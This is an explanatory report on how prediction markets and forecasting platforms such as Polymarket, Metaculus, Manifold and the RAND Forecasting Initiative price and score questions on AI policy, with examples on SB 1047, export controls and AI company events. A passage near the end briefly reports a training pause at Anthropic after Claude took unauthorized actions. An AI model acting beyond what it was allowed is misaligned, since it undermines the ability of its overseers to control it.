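# Prediction markets and forecasting platforms as inputs to AI policy

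## How markets and forecasting platforms turn opinions into probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so they can read the price as a probability. A forecasting platform instead collects estimates from forecasters, combines them into a probability and scores each person for accuracy. Sites of both types now carry questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a legislature will pass an AI bill or a government will tighten controls on chip exports. Their advocates want policymakers to use the forecasts for planning and early warning.

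While California's Senate Bill 1047 was pending, traders on the prediction market Polymarket and forecasters on the platform Metaculus were both predicting whether it would become law by the end of September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February to impose safety rules on AI companies. According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the State Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the amended text 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

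### Buying and selling a probability

An event contract on SB 1047 paid $1 if the bill became law by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, a page of Polymarket trading records, shows 519 traders and about $554,000 in trades.

Suppose a Yes contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the bill has a 40% chance of passing. She has a 40% chance of gaining 70 cents and a 60% chance of losing 30, so her expected gain is 10 cents per contract. If she buys a thousand contracts, she risks $300 and expects to make $100. Buying makes sense for her at any price below 40 cents.

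Every trade needs someone to take the other side. Traders post orders, such as to buy 500 contracts at 29 cents or sell 200 at 31, and the exchange matches them when a buyer is willing to pay a seller's price. Our trader's purchases use up the cheapest offers first, so the price climbs as she buys. A trader who believes the chance is only 20% can buy No contracts at 70 cents, which he values at 80, so he too expects to gain 10 cents. Together, the two traders put up the dollar that one of them will collect. When news arrives, people who think the old price is wrong trade against it until the gap between the price and their own estimates is too small to be worth trading on.

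Economists disagree about whether a price of 30 cents means a 30% probability. In 2006, Charles Manski modelled a market in which every trader has the same budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 30 cents, this market balances only if exactly 30% of traders buy Yes. The price therefore shows how many traders think the chance is above 30%, but not how far their beliefs are from 30%, so the average belief across all traders could be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders do not stake everything on a small edge. If traders bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, it is usually close to that average. So a price is a fair summary of what traders believe, provided they bet cautiously and the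 people with the most money are not unusually wrong.

The sites differ in what people stake and who may take part. Polymarket, which launched in 2020, takes cryptocurrency and sets no cap on how much one person can bet. It blocked US customers while SB 1047 was before the governor, so the Californians who followed the bill most closely could not take part. It readmitted Americans in December 2025. Kalshi, open since 2021, is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees event contracts. Its customers are adults who trade in dollars, mostly on sport.

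Manifold runs on play money. Anyone can open an account, receive a starting balance and write their own questions. While Newsom was deciding, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* was at 17% for a signature, 77% for a veto and 6% for neither. A California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it, so the implied chance of enactment was 23%. Prices for rival outcomes have to add up to about 100%, because a trader who could buy all three for 95% of the payout would be sure of a profit.

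### Asking people directly

Metaculus users make forecasts without buying anything. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin founded the site in 2015 with the data scientist Max Wainwright, and anyone can sign up. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters are motivated by accuracy leaderboards, medals and cash prizes in tournaments, and the satisfaction of being right. On the Metaculus question *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, each forecaster set a probability with a slider and could revise it until the question closed.

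Metaculus's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the site's example, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the figure starts at 70%. Cedar joins the next day at 20%, and the figure drops to 60%, the middle of the three forecasts. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. The site hides the figure when a question opens, so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones, and excludes bots' forecasts from it by default.

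A median limits the effect of any one extreme forecast. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median would still have been 60%. But this also limits the influence of experts. A comment quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that "you can't size your bets", meaning that someone with excellent reason to think the crowd is wrong counts for no more than someone guessing. On a market, that person could keep buying. Metaculus tried giving more weight to forecasters with better records, in a separate figure that it retired in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted figure had an average error score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the plain Community Prediction, so the weighting reduced the error very little that year.

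Those figures are Brier scores, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Manifold's forecast of a 23% chance that SB 1047 would become law scores 0.23², or about 0.05, because the bill did not become law.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Take an event whose true chance is 70%:

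- A forecaster who reports 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- A forecaster who exaggerates to 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

For a true chance *p* and a report *r*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rewarding forecasters with a score equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% would earn 0.72 on average, and a false 5% would earn 0.80.

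Metaculus bases its own rankings on logarithmic scores, which are also proper but penalize confident mistakes more heavily. Its Baseline score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. A 50% forecast earns nothing and a perfect one earns almost 100. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect 28 points if they report 80%, but only 21 if they report 90%. Tournament prizes depend on a Peer score, which compares each forecaster's logarithmic score with everybody else's. Metaculus averages both scores over the whole life of a question, so a good early forecast earns more than a good late one.

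Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, because a forecast of zero for something that then happened would score minus infinity. On Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), about a moratorium provision in a federal budget bill, 19 forecasters were at 0.1%. Their actual estimates may have been one in a thousand or one in a million. The difference hardly matters for a budget provision, but it would matter to anyone using the site to watch for rare disasters.

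Forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results, but only over many questions. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. In late 2025 the crowd on Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) at one point gave that state's AI bill a 58.8% chance of becoming law by early February, up almost 28 points in a day. The governor signed the bill in December, but that one result doesn't show whether 58.8% was a good forecast.

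A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 20 of 100 bills pass, a forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one bill from another. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16. A second forecaster gives a 68% chance to 25 of the bills, of which 17 pass, and a 4% chance to the other 75, of which three pass. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.08, and is more useful to a policymaker because the forecasts separate the bills likely to pass from the rest.

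### Who decides what happened

Platforms score forecasts and pay out contracts only after resolution, which is a ruling on whether the event happened, based on criteria written in advance. Resolution was easy for SB 1047 because Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Polymarket's rules kept trading open for one more day in case the legislature overrode him, and in the last recorded trades a Yes contract cost a tenth of a cent.

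Anyone who compares forecasts across sites has to compare the wording of the questions too. For California Senate Bill 1047, Polymarket's criterion was that the bill "becomes law", while Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, a play-money copy of the Metaculus question, required that the governor sign it. If Newsom had done nothing, the bill would have become law without a signature, and the two questions, read literally, would have had opposite answers. Manifold's traders had put the chance of the bill becoming law that way at 6%.

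Platforms differ in who or what determines a question's result. Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus. They may rule it Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Nobody gets a score in either case. Kalshi names a source in the contract. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* identifies the Library of Congress as the source for a contract on federal AI legislation. On Polymarket, holders of a crypto token vote when somebody disputes a proposed result. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides.

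New York's RAISE Act tested Manifold's practice of letting a question's author decide the outcome. *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* allowed for amendments unless they produced "a fundamentally different bill". Its author had also said that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, would not count as the RAISE Act becoming law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that she did so under a deal to amend it in January. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the final act in many cases directly copies the text of SB 53. Because the result fell between the two criteria, the question's author sold their own position and gave the old text, the new text and the criteria to two AI models, with a poll of colleagues as a tie-breaker. Both models answered that the act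 had become law, and the market paid out on 9 January. The procedure was open and fairly careful, but traders in the final weeks were betting partly on how the rules would be read. A policymaker who took the price as a forecast of New York law would have missed that.

### Forecasts with an "if"

Policymakers usually want to know what a bill would do, so they need a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Metaculus collects these forecasts through paired questions. For example, one question might cover the chance of a serious AI incident if a bill passes, and the other the chance if it fails. Once the bill's fate is known, the site annuls the question whose condition wasn't met and scores the other as usual. Markets can do the same by cancelling trades and returning the money.

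Manifold listed a question of this type, on whether an AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if SB 1047 became law. The bill was vetoed, so the forecast's accuracy could never be checked. The same is true of one forecast in every pair that asks what would happen if a policy were adopted and if it were not.

A more basic problem is that a conditional probability does not measure an effect. Suppose forecasters had put the chance of such damage at 3% with the law and 2% without it. They could have done so without thinking the law dangerous. The whole difference could come from the possibility of a frightening incident in September, which would have made Newsom more likely to sign and would also have been a sign of worse to come.

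### The case for putting the numbers to use

A forecast of whether Newsom would sign the bill could help the people who had to prepare for his decision, though not Newsom himself. Suppose the state attorney general's office, which would have had to enforce the law, could have prepared early for $1 million and saved $5 million if he signed. Preparing would have been worthwhile at any probability above 20%, so Manifold's 23% would just have justified it.

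The usual argument for expecting a price to reflect more information than the office's own lawyers have comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered pieces, among people who know their own trade and their own town. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise on it, though hardly any of them know why. Hayek concluded that planners should leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices coordinate them. Advocates of prediction markets accept his premise but want planners to use the prices. If a legislative aide and a company lobbyist each know something about a bill, a contract on the bill gives both a reason to trade on what they know, and an official can read the resulting price. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people buy tin to use it, while a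 market on a state bill may attract hardly anyone who needs the contract for anything but a bet.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and an investor in Polymarket, described the platform in *From Prediction Markets to Info Finance* (2024) as a betting site for those who bet and a news site for those who only read the charts. On this view, which requires the least of officials, a policymaker reads the price alongside the headlines and treats a sudden move as a reason to find out more.

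The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project identified its most accurate volunteers, trained people in probability and pooled their estimates. Metaculus credits Tetlock's work with showing that pooled forecasts could beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock wants policymakers to demand numerical forecasts from advisers, score them, and listen more to the advisers who score well. For distant events, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that officials write several scenarios and a set of short-term forecasting questions for each. The answers would show early which scenario was coming about.

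In their 2008 *Science* article, *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, Kenneth Arrow and 21 co-authors, including Hanson and Tetlock, asked US regulators to allow small-stakes markets at universities and public agencies, and inside companies. An agency would run a market on questions it was unsure about and use the price as one input to its own decisions.

The economist Robin Hanson would go further and use market prices to decide which bills become law. Under his proposed system, futarchy, citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on its level if a given bill passed and if it did not. Bets on whichever case did not occur would be called off. If market prices clearly indicated that welfare would be higher with the bill, it would become law. Officials would measure welfare afterwards but would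 have no discretion over the bill.

Futarchy therefore depends on reading conditional prices as effects, and events like the September incident that might have swayed Newsom invalidate that reading. Hanson replies that the distortion arises when decision-makers know something traders don't. He would let insiders trade, and would decide a small share of proposals at random so that the choice itself revealed no information. A legislature might let insiders trade, but it is hard to imagine one agreeing to pass or reject even a few AI bills by lottery.

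## Which AI questions are forecast and who has used the answers

Most of those who have commissioned forecasts on AI policy so far are researchers who advise officials, and their longest-running project began at Georgetown University in 2020. No legislature has tried futarchy on an AI bill.

### Breaking a broad question into small ones

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, set up a forecasting platform called Foretell to give policymakers data on technology and security. CSET's researchers started by asking what the world would look like in 2025, a question too vague to score. They wrote three scenarios, which differed in how tense relations between the United States and China became and how well the AI industry did. For each scenario they listed developments that would be early signs of it, and for each development they chose at least one statistic.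 Foretell's users then forecast the statistics, which included the value of US-China trade and Defense Department contracts for AI.

The researchers compared each forecast with a projection of the historical trend. For US-China trade in 2020, the trend projection was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. To put questions about trade and visas, for example, on the same scale, the researchers divided each difference from the projection by the width of its 95% confidence interval, which was $151 billion for trade. The crowd's forecast was 0.8 interval widths below the trend and the actual figure was 0.5 below, so the crowd's error was 0.3 and the trend's was 0.5.

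On the first 16 statistics to resolve, the crowd's average error was 0.28, against 0.54 for the trend. The crowd was closer on nine and the trend on two, and CSET counted the other five as ties. A trend line is a weak baseline, though. The largest departure from trend was in the share of software engineering jobs open to remote work, which any analyst in 2020 could have predicted would rise because of the pandemic. Without that statistic, the crowd's average error is still lower, at roughly 0.3 against 0.5. CSET warned that the sample was small and that some forecasters may have seen part of the data they were predicting.

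On the broad question, early forecasts favoured two outcomes, both with rising US-China tension and more military spending on AI research. CSET presented this to policymakers in general as a demonstration of the method, without tying it to a particular decision.

### Export controls and Chinese chipmaking

Foretell later became INFER. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took on INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's chief executive at the time, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and, before that, directed IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that Tetlock's team won. According to the initiative's report *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), users made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, and a selected group of 50 "Pro" forecasters consistently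 outperformed the wider crowd.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered controls during 2025 on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The crowd's forecast fell from 55% on 9 May 2025 to 10% by about 11 December.

The Biden administration had issued a rule of this kind in January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three tiers and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before it was due to take full effect, and promised a replacement.

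Most of the 45-point fall could have come from the approaching deadline, even if the administration had not turned against controls. Suppose forecasters thought in May that a new rule was equally likely to arrive on any day, at a rate that made the chance 55% by New Year. If seven months then passed with no rule, the same rate would leave a chance of about 7% for the last three weeks. The crowd's forecast was 10%. An official who wanted to know whether policy had changed would have needed a question with a rolling deadline, such as whether a rule would appear within the next six months.

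A much narrower follow-up question ran from November 2025 to the end of July 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) counted only rules whose text named AI models, their weights or their training, that concerned models at or near the frontier, and that applied broadly rather than to a single country. A new ban on selling chips to China alone would not have counted, though it would seem to fit the headline of the earlier question. A company that sells chips to China could therefore have faced new restrictions a week after this question showed a very low probability. A rule with an effective date inside the period would count even if the government delayed enforcing it, which is sensible after what happened to the Diffusion rule.

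A RAND team studying China's semiconductor industry also asked the crowd for forecasts on lithography, the step in chipmaking in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The team wanted to know how US export controls were shaping China's strategy, and it compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. One member, Ying Yi Dang, expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". The Forecasting Initiative's overview gives no probability from this work and reports no decision that changed because of it. RAND (2025) offers decision-makers both numerical forecasts and the forecasters' written reasons. The reasons may have been more useful to this team, since Dang's stated interest was in the key factors behind China's options.

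The overview also mentions an unnamed US government client that asked for forecasts on several security questions, including China's AI technology. The client wanted them for a wider effort to alert decision-makers to unlikely events with large consequences. Of all these uses, this came closest to a government directly asking the crowd about AI.

### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing leading AI systems. The organisers wanted to find out which policies would most reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They hoped the results would help US policymakers.

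About 20 people took part, a mix of Metaculus's professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy. As at Foretell, the work began with scenarios. The four scenarios for 2030 differed in how fast AI advanced, whether one developer or several led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Participants ranked the developments that would make each scenario more likely. For the top 20 or so, the organisers identified steps that the US government or the leading companies could take, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

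Metaculus reported the median forecast for each question, but only five or six people answered a typical one. It advised readers to treat the figures as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little new evidence could change them substantially. Some definitions also need careful reading. A "moderate catastrophe" was a disaster that led a head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. This criterion is easy to check, but a minister's statement of concern after a fairly small accident would meet it.

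One pair of the workshop's conditional forecasts concerned how many developers would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrives, depending on policies on AI hardware. Developers counted if they had carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the computing power used for the first such system. The median chance of more than ten such developers in 2030 was 51% under one condition and 68% under the other. Metaculus described the number of developers as an "effect" of hardware policies, but the forecasts alone don't show that the policies caused the difference. Governments may find hardware controls easier to adopt in a world where only a few companies could build such systems anyway, in which case some of the 17-point gap would exist even if the controls did nothing.

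### When a good law looks dangerous

The gap between a conditional forecast and an effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, with a 40% chance that it is high. Legislators see warning signs that forecasters do not, so they are much more likely to pass a safety law when the danger is high. The law reduces the risk of a serious incident in both cases:

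| | Danger high | Danger low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the law passes | 70% | 10% |
| Incident risk with the law | 40% | 5% |
| Incident risk without the law | 50% | 10% |

Now take 100 such situations. Danger is high in 40 of them, and the law passes in 28 of those. Danger is low in the other 60, and the law passes in six. Forecasters who know all this but cannot see the danger itself would reason as follows:

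- With the law, there are 28 high-danger and 6 low-danger situations. The expected number of incidents is 28 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.05 = 11.5, out of 34 situations, so the risk is 34%.
- Without the law, there are 12 high-danger and 54 low-danger situations. The expected number of incidents is 12 × 0.5 + 54 × 0.1 = 11.4, out of 66 situations, so the risk is 17%.

The law cuts the risk by seven percentage points, since there would be 19 incidents if legislators passed it in all 100 situations and 26 if they never passed it. Comparing the two forecasts nevertheless makes the law appear to double the risk. Better forecasters or a bigger crowd would not remove this error, because both forecasts are already correct.

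Hanson would let insiders trade. If legislators' staff traded before the vote, everyone could tell from the price whether the danger was high. The two forecasts would then be 40% with the law and 50% without it if the danger was high, or 5% and 10% if it was low, and comparing them would show how useful the law is. This works well for a price read just before a vote, but not for a forecast made years ahead, like those from the AI Pathways workshop, because the evidence that will sway legislators does not exist yet and nobody can trade on it.

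Hanson's other remedy, deciding some cases at random, works because a random choice does not depend on the danger. But if a coin toss decided only one bill in twenty in this example, the forecasts from ordinary conditional contracts would be 33% and 18%, hardly better than before. To get the true 19% and 26%, the exchange would have to cancel all bets on bills that a coin toss did not decide. That would be 95% of all bets, so traders would have little reason to study a bill.

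An easier remedy is to ask a separate pair of questions for each level of danger. Forecasters could estimate the risk with and without the law, first assuming that AI models pass some test of dangerous ability and then assuming that they fail it. This removes the part of the distortion that comes from the danger the test measures. Legislators may also react to other things, such as public alarm after an accident, which would still bias the comparison.

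### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, puts such questions to panels of experts and skilled forecasters. Its *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's main lines of work, on subjects including AI progress, biological weapons and nuclear risk.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if those models had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic DNA was mandatory. The last two figures assume equally capable models,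 so a difference in capability cannot explain the gap between them. They are still opinions about what safeguards would do, and nobody will be able to score both because the two scenarios cannot both happen.

Most of these experts expected models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. This was probably the study's most useful result for an official, because the experts had said in advance that this ability would raise the risk fivefold.

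On more distant questions, the institute's panels have mainly shown how much forecasters disagree. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuasive ones, but the two groups hardly converged. Policymakers who have to choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of about eight, cannot wait until 2100 to learn the outcome.

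The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, is partly a response to this. Several hundred experts regularly answer questions about AI, so that their short-term forecasts build up a record before anyone has to rely on their long-term ones. The institute has also surveyed economists about AI's economic effects, which matter to governments that plan budgets years ahead.

### Markets on what AI companies will do

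Markets on what a single company will do, or what will happen to it, have attracted the most attention. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to remove safety restrictions from its usage policy. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* used prediction markets to judge how badly the designation had hurt the company. A contract that tracked Anthropic's expected value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion but recovered within a day or two, and *Mantic Monday* concluded from this that the designation had had no effect. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $500 billion during 2026 fell from 90% to 76%,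 then rose to 83%.

This method avoids the problem in the law example because it compares prices just before and just after a surprise, rather than comparing two different worlds. But it measures only the effect that traders expect. If they thought the government would soon back down, the price would recover even though a designation in full force would have done serious damage.

Officials could also have followed the dispute itself on Polymarket. Struct's *will anthropic make a deal with the pentagon* records $102,000 in trades by 593 traders on whether the two sides would agree by the end of April to any commercial deal for Defense Department staff to use Anthropic's models. Other contracts drew far less money. Orrery's *The market moved* reports a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, based on a market with $10,400 in trades.

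On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St. told investors in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) that the figure was far too high to ignore, because a pause would hurt suppliers of chips and power.

Anyone following the news already had good reason to think a pause was possible. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) had reported on an earlier, partial pause at the company on 1 September. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The market price added a probability that a pause would happen by a set date.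 It may also have reflected what people close to the company knew, but an outsider could not tell.

Neither Polymarket's post nor the 24/7 Wall St. article gave the amount traded or defined a pause. The definition matters because, on a loose reading, Anthropic had already paused before October began. An earlier Metaculus question, copied in Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, was stricter and required a company to announce that, for safety reasons, it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time. OpenAI's step in September would probably have qualified if it had come before the question's deadline at the end of 2025.

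On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start, planned for November, was delayed by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement came a month after the contract's deadline and concerned a run that had not begun, so a trader who bet against a pause in October could have won the bet without foreseeing the delay. A regulator or a chip supplier would have cared much more about the delay than about the exact meaning of "pause".

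### What governments have done with forecasts

There is no documented case of a government changing a decision on AI because of any of these forecasts. Governments' difficulty in using forecasts predates AI forecasting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, describes how US intelligence agencies paid for extensive research on crowd forecasting and then struggled to use it. According to the memo, internal politics caused much of the failure to bring forecasting training and numerical probabilities into intelligence analysis, and leaders gave busy analysts little incentive to take part.

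To measure accuracy in its research tournaments, IARPA needed many questions that were quick to write and easy to resolve, which made them less relevant to policy. The memo therefore recommends that officials who will use a forecast help write the question. On export controls, for example, an official could have said beforehand whether a rule aimed only at China should count. The memo also proposes that agencies include forecasts in regular intelligence briefings, as a supplement to conventional analysis, and give policymakers a simple way to request them.

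The memo also proposes a review of how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. Without one, an official could act on a forecast and leave no public record of it, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it first appears. The memo suggests that agencies could also use forecasts to find where their staff disagree, including on concerns that people hesitate to raise in front of their superiors. This use doesn't depend on the crowd being more accurate than the analysts.

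## How far the probabilities can be trusted

Most other uses of a forecast depend on its accuracy, and a market price is unlikely to be accurate if hardly anyone trades. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, found in his study of trading for the magazine Asterisk (2026) that roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi went on sport, and over 80% on Polymarket went on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections.

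### What people trade on

Schwarz searched about 194,000 markets, nearly all from January 2024 to early March 2026, for ones that might inform someone other than a bettor. He discarded whole categories, such as sport, weather and celebrities, which left 13,500. He then used his own company's AI tools to sort these by how a reader could use them, and adjusted the criteria until he was satisfied with the result. This left 6,797 potentially useful markets, or 3.5% of the total. Another analyst would have selected a different set. For example, Schwarz left out election results, partly because polls already give good odds.

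The useful group included 1,710 policy markets, with $1.42 billion in trades. Almost half of that money went on three subjects: a US government shutdown, a ban on TikTok, and whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve. The median policy market had drawn about $30,000 by the end of 2025, far less than the SB 1047 contract's $554,000. Schwarz thought most highly of 196 markets on tariffs, because businesses could act on them. He found a few dozen AI markets, mostly about which company would have the top model on a given date. They drew $25 million in trades, about a sixth of the total for TikTok.

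Markets with more trading were not always more accurate. Schwarz compared each market's outcome with its prices 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, he found no statistically significant relationship. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people who know little about the subject, or that a few large bettors may account for most of the volume. He could not compare the two exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold because too few of their questions overlapped.

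For early warning, the study's most important distinction is between monitoring a known risk and detecting a new one. Schwarz counted 2,821 markets that track risks, with $3.8 billion in trades. During a war, traders revise the chance of a strike from hour to hour, and a shipping company can use the price to decide on a route. But somebody has to think of a risk before there can be a contract on it, and few people trade on it until the story is big. Schwarz had not seen a news report whose source was a market.

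Kalshi's early record on COVID-19 shows that traders can misjudge even a risk that a market covers. When the exchange opened in 2021, it offered weekly questions on case numbers, which drew an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders put the chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a late-December week at 3%, and cases did pass that number. An office that watches for AI dangers could use markets to follow those already on its list, such as a pause in training at a leading company, but there will be no market on a kind of accident that nobody has thought of.

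Schwarz now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, and his article ends by predicting that people will put their questions to AI models instead of markets. Others can check his trading totals against the exchanges' records, but his opinion of how useful the markets are deserves more caution.

### Paying for trades that would not otherwise happen

A thin market has a circular problem: people stay away because there is nobody to trade with. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. It sets prices with a cost function, which Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* gives as

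C = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)).

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of contracts the program has sold on outcome *i*, and *b* is an amount the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the increase in C that the purchase causes. The price of outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of that term over all outcomes, so prices always add up to 100%.

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and there are two outcomes, Yes and No, both starting at 50%. A trader who believes the chance of Yes is 80% keeps buying Yes until the price reaches 80%. She buys 1,000 × ln 4 = 1,386 contracts for 1,000 × ln 2.5 = $916. If she is right, she expects to collect 0.8 × $1,386 = $1,109, a profit of $193. The sponsor supplies that profit and gets a better forecast. However much people trade, the sponsor cannot lose more than *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, here $693.

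Manifold uses a similar program. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers, and a sponsor there can instead pay people to post orders close to the current price. Empiricrafting's 2026 proposal, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, asks AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists to do this for contracts on AI's economic effects. The contracts would cover employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead, so that a government could see which jobs to retrain people for. They would resolve on figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes estimates for about 830 occupations. Other contracts would cover AI capabilities.

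Two contracts at each of three horizons for 830 occupations would make 4,980 markets. With Hanson's program and *b* = $1,000, the sponsors could lose at most about $3.5 million in total, which a large AI company could easily afford. But $193 is a small reward for researching the future of an occupation such as bookkeeping, and raising the reward tenfold would also raise the maximum loss tenfold. Empiricrafting admits that nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough. In a comment on the proposal, a Metaculus employee points to a cheaper, existing alternative, a tournament on labour automation with $35,000 in prizes and a team of paid professional forecasters.

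Sponsors seem more likely to bias the choice of questions than the prices. Another reader objects that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a confident price with no new information behind it, but sponsors would pay for orders without choosing the price, and a trader who thought the prevailing view mistaken could profit by betting against it. However, an AI company might gladly fund a contract on test scores and never fund one on layoffs among its customers' staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The proposal would come closer to that independence if companies and donors paid into a common fund and outsiders chose the questions.

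### Waiting years to be paid

Empiricrafting warns that traders in a contract that runs for years need a return at least equal to the risk-free rate, because their money could earn interest elsewhere. This can badly distort the price of an unlikely event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain AI disaster happens within four years, and every well-informed trader puts the chance at 3%. If Yes costs 17 cents, No costs 83. A buyer of No can expect 97 cents after four years, but 83 cents in a savings account at 4% would also grow to 97 cents. Traders therefore have no reason to bet the price of Yes any lower, and an official could read it as a 17% chance of disaster when informed traders believe the chance is 3%.

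An exchange can remove the distortion by paying the market rate of interest on money held in contracts. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward on some long-running markets in 2025. Rates and eligible markets change, so anyone reading a long-dated contract's price as a probability has to check its terms first.

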